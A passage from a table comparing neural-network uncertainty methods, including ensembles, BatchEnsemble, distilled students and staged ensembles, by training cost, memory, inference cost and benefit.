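| Full covariance per class | 1.004, plus retraining for spectral normalisation | 17 GB | about 2 | A density that allows each class its own shape |
| Five networks | 5 | 512 MB | 5 | Better accuracy and calibration, and a measure of disagreement |
| Five networks with FGSM | 10 | 512 MB | 5 | Further gains on some datasets |
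| BatchEnsemble, four members | about 4 | just over 102 MB | about 4 | Better calibration in some larger networks, but little disagreement |
| 32 last layers | slightly over 1 | about 360 MB | 1.02 | Some disagreement, limited by the shared features |
| Student of five networks | 6 to 8 | 102 MB | 1 | An approximation of the ensemble's average |
| Staged ensemble of five | 5 | 512 MB | 1.4 if 10% are doubtful | The full ensemble's answer on inputs that the first network doubts |
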